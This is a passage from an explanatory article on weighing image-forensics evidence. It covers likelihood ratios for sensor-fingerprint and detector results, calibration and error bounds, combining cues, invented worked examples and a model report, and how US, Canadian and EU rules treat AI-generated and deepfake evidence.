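On this scale, the detector's flag is only moderate support, though a 90 percent detection rate with 1 percent false alarms sounds more impressive.

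### Why the report must name the rival account

How strongly a match supports one camera depends on which other cameras might have taken the picture. In the 2009 Flickr test, a PCE above 60 occurred for 97.6 percent of pictures compared with the right camera and 0.0024 percent compared with a wrong one, a ratio of about 41,000. Most of the wrong cameras were presumably of other models. Loison and colleagues tested iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running iOS 26.1, and the wrong phone was always the same model with the same software. A PCE above the threshold they set for these phones was only 2.2 times as common for the right phone as for a wrong one (11.2 / 5). Their corrected score raised the ratio to 19.

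If a suspect says that a housemate with an identical phone took the picture, the figure of 41,000 is irrelevant.

Ordinary editing is often the most important alternative explanation for spectral evidence. Decoder peaks may be hundreds of times as common in generated pictures as in untouched photographs, but they may be about as common in real photographs enlarged with an AI tool as in generated pictures.

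Forgery is harder to assess because a forger can choose the strength of a planted fingerprint. A high PCE may therefore be as probable for a forgery as for a genuine match, though few people have the motive and skill to make a forgery. The triangle test can help, but Geradts stresses that even a positive result is one line of evidence and doesn't prove anyone's intent or identity. Examiners should weigh it together with the picture's origin and processing history.

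An examiner should take the competing accounts from the dispute, because one who chooses the rival account after seeing the measurement can always find a rival that is easy to refute.

### Calibrating scores on known images

To estimate the two probabilities, the analyst scores images whose history is known and counts how often scores like the one in the case occur under each account. These images need to have had the same kind of processing as the disputed one. Few will have exactly the same score as the disputed image, so the analyst counts those within a range around that score or fits a smooth curve to the scores.

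A flag combines weak and strong scores. The invented figures below describe the detector with the 90 percent and 1 percent rates, with its threshold at 0.5:

| Score | Share of fakes | Share of genuine pictures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 60% | 0.2% | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 30% | 0.8% | 38 |
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

If 1 percent of pictures are fake, about 75 percent of the pictures in the top row are fake, compared with 27 percent in the middle row. Reporting both only as "flagged" would give them the same weight.

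A learned detector's score may look like a probability without being one. Boato and colleagues observe that detectors' confidence scores are rarely calibrated, and that nobody knows much about how they behave on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. One remedy the paper suggests is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen on known images. For example, a score of 97 percent means odds of about 32 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 3.48. If the constant is 2, the result is 1.74, which corresponds to a score of 85 percent. Scaling changes only the stated confidence, and the AUC stays the same because the pictures keep their order.

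They also suggest the Brier score, which measures whether stated confidence is justified. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a detector calls ten pictures fake with 97 percent confidence and eight of them are fake, its Brier score is 0.19. If it had stated 80 percent each time, the score would have been 0.16.

Even a well-calibrated probability depends on the share of fakes among the pictures used for calibration. If half of them were fake, a stated 90 percent probability that a picture is fake corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1 percent of pictures are fake, the same ratio gives a probability of about 8 percent. This is another reason to report the ratio.

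Loison and colleagues say that casework would require calibration on pictures from the same phone model and software version. Their results for the Pixel 10 phones suggest that even this may not be enough. Scores against the wrong phone followed similar distributions across phones, but scores against the right phone varied widely and fell into two separate ranges. All the exceptionally high scores came from landscape pictures, and the cause is unclear. An analyst who wants to know how often a suspect's phone produces a given score should therefore take test pictures with that phone, in the same orientation as the disputed picture.

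### How much a clean test can prove

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 1,920 independent comparisons between pictures and phones that did not take them exceeded the match threshold, the upper bound on the false match rate would be about 0.16 percent. Even if the method always recognised the right phone, a report could then state a likelihood ratio of at most about 640, which is moderately strong support. Stating a ratio of 10,000 would require about 30,000 such comparisons without a false match. Calculating a tiny probability from a bell curve doesn't avoid this limit, because false matches in the Flickr test were far more common than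 the curve predicted.

The 1,920 comparisons with wrong phones by Loison and colleagues were not independent, because they cover only 96 pairs of a source phone and a wrong phone, with 20 pictures each. If two phones share a pattern, all 20 pictures may score high together. In the worst case, the study is equivalent to 96 comparisons. If none of those had exceeded the threshold, the bound would be about 3 percent and the largest defensible ratio about 33.

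The analyst must also fix the threshold before seeing the test scores. Otherwise, the analyst could get zero false matches by setting it just above the highest score from a wrong phone.

### Combining cues without counting them twice

When two cues are independent under both accounts, their likelihood ratios multiply. A shadow conflict with a ratio of 20 and a spectral peak with a ratio of 30 would have a combined ratio of 600. Multiplying is wrong if one innocent cause can produce both cues.

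If a missing sensor fingerprint and a lack of fine detail each appear in 80 percent of inserts and in 1 percent of comparable areas of genuine photographs, each sign has a likelihood ratio of 80. The two ratios can't be multiplied to give 6,400, because software that blurs a background removes both the fingerprint and the detail, so genuine areas that show one sign often show the other. If both signs appear together in 70 percent of inserts and 0.6 percent of genuine areas, the correct combined ratio is 70 / 0.6, or about 117. Once the analyst knows that the fingerprint is missing, the lack of detail makes the evidence only about 1.5 times as strong.

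The safest way to combine related cues is to count how often they occur together in known images, as in this calculation. If there are too few images for that, the analyst can report the stronger cue and mention the other without raising the stated strength of support.

Boato and colleagues also want a combined score to reflect each tool's reliability and the correlations between tools. They criticise majority votes and weighted averages because the final number doesn't show which cues produced it, and they suggest probabilistic models instead.

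A cue the analyst looked for and didn't find also has a likelihood ratio. If 60 percent of inserts and 1 percent of genuine photographs show a boundary in the demosaicing pattern, then finding no boundary has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. Leaving out that result would overstate the evidence for an insert by a factor of about 2.5.

### When the answer should be "inconclusive"

An analyst should answer "inconclusive" when the likelihood ratio is close to 1 against a rival account that the court takes seriously, when no reference pictures resemble the disputed one, or when reliable cues conflict and the analyst can't explain why. If one cue gives a ratio of 20 and another gives 0.05, the product is 1, but reporting this as "50 percent likely to be fake" would hide the conflict and assume that fakes and genuine pictures were equally common to begin with.

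In *Don't Guess, Escalate*, Boato and colleagues propose building this answer into an AI agent that would choose forensic tools for each picture, combine their results, report a confidence level, and abstain when the evidence is weak or contradictory. They would also adapt the decision threshold to the user, since a mistake has different consequences for a newsroom, a social network and a police force. The agent would record which models and versions it used, with which settings and in what order, so that someone else could repeat the analysis. The article doesn't test such an agent.

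Conformal prediction is one way for a program to decide when to abstain. A simple version scores the new picture, with fakes tending to score higher, and compares it with 99 known genuine pictures and 99 known fakes. If only 2 of the genuine pictures score as high as the new one, then 3 of 100 reach that score, counting the new picture itself. That is below a chosen limit of 5 percent, so the program rules out "genuine". If 40 of the fakes score as low as the new picture, "fake" remains possible, and the program answers "fake". For another picture, the corresponding figures might be 13 percent for genuine pictures and 9 percent for fakes. The program can then rule out neither label, so it answers "inconclusive". If it rules out both labels, the picture is unlike either collection, and a person should examine it.

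If new genuine pictures resemble the reference ones, the program will wrongly rule out "genuine" for at most about 5 percent of them. Boato and colleagues describe such methods as limiting errors in the cases where the program gives a definite answer, but the simple version limits them only across all pictures. Out of 100 genuine pictures, the program might answer "inconclusive" for 80, "genuine" for 15 and "fake" for 5, so a quarter of its definite answers would be wrong. A report should therefore state how often the program answers "inconclusive" and how often its definite answers are wrong.

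### A model report

This invented report concerns a photograph of a van outside a warehouse. A claimant gave it to an insurer, along with the camera.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Did someone insert the van from another picture? We compared this with two rival accounts: that the camera recorded the van and nobody altered it, and that the camera recorded the van and someone later smoothed that part of the picture. |
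| Signals | The camera's sensor fingerprint is missing from the van. The van's JPEG blocks do not line up with those around it. |
| Region | An area of 770 by 570 pixels on the side of the van. The tyres are too dark to test. |
| Method | We estimated the fingerprint from 50 out-of-focus pictures of bright sky, taken with the claimant's camera, and correlated it with the region's noise residual. We located the JPEG grid from the jumps in brightness between blocks. We fixed both thresholds in advance. The appendix lists the software versions and settings. |
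| Values | The correlation is 0.001, and we would expect 0.060 for an untouched area of this brightness and texture. The van's JPEG grid is shifted 3 pixels to the right and 5 pixels down. |
| Reference pictures | We measured one area of the same size in each of 600 unedited pictures from this camera, saved in the same way. The lowest correlation was 0.021, and no grid was shifted. We also made 500 composites with vehicles from other cameras' pictures. The fingerprint was missing from 485 inserts, and 440 showed both signals. |
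| Innocent explanations checked | The region is neither dark, overexposed nor heavily textured. We smoothed one area in each of 200 other pictures from this camera. The fingerprint disappeared from 118 of these areas, but no grid shifted. |
| Strength of support | The two signals together are at least 170 times as probable if someone inserted the van as if nobody altered it (moderately strong support). They are at least 55 times as probable if someone inserted the van as if someone smoothed that area (moderate support). |
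| Limits | The findings do not show who inserted the van, when, or whether a van was there that day. We cannot exclude the possibility that someone planted both signals to discredit a genuine photograph. |

The figures of 170 and 55 depend on the size of the tests. The two signals appeared together in 88 percent of the composites. They appeared together in none of the 600 untouched pictures, so the upper bound on their rate there is 0.5 percent, and the ratio is 88 / 0.5, or 176. They also appeared together in none of the 200 smoothed pictures, where the bound is 1.5 percent and the ratio is 59. The report rounds both ratios down and doesn't multiply separate ratios for the two signals.

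The shifted grid is the strongest evidence against smoothing. The fingerprint was missing from 97 percent of the inserts and 59 percent of the smoothed areas, so its absence alone gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. An examiner who had tested only the fingerprint, and only against untouched pictures, would have reported moderately strong support for insertion and missed smoothing, the best innocent explanation.

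The insurer still has to weigh the other evidence. If that evidence made the chance of an insert, rather than an untouched picture, 1 in 10, a ratio of 170 would raise it to about 95 percent. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the same ratio would raise it to only about 15 percent.

### What courts require

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert in a US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed points a judge may consider, including whether the method can be tested, its known or potential error rate, peer review, and acceptance among specialists. The official note to a 2023 amendment also warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their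 method is subjective. The model report gives a judge much of this information.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee, which Furman chairs, drafted a new Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

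Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance it and redrafted it for further study. Under the new text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

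The draft covers evidence that its owner admits came from AI, such as a detector's score. The committee is separately considering what to do about fakes presented as genuine.

Courts already have to decide what to do when a party suggests, without evidence, that a recording is fake. In *State v. Amyda*, decided in October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction that rested partly on a video of sexual abuse. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video, even though police never found the device that recorded it. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation didn't raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

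A measured inconsistency in the recording itself would be a more specific objection, though a court would still have to judge its strength. Police never found the device, so an analyst couldn't have used it to take new reference pictures for a fingerprint test.

Canadian judges received similar advice in October 2026, when the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines are not binding and create no new law (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). They warn that fabricated evidence may pass as genuine and that people may dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They advise judges to consider claims of fakery seriously, but not to accept them just because the technology exists, and to decide on the evidence as a whole.

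A Canadian team is building a free tool to help courts detect AI-generated evidence. It combines several algorithms that vote on each item. According to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), Maura Grossman, who co-directs the project, has tried it on two real cases, and the algorithms did not agree enough to be useful in either. Grossman partly blames compression and lost metadata, since the original file is often gone by the time a case reaches court. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this will happen. Giving no answer was probably better than forcing a verdict, but a tool that rarely gives an answer is little use to a judge. Grossman says someone will still have to testify about the reasons for a conclusion.

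The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, developers of these systems will have to disclose accuracy figures, build in automatic logging, and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to that date. They would normally apply to a learned detector that police use in this way, but probably not to a program that only calculates a PCE, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that simply carries out rules written by people.
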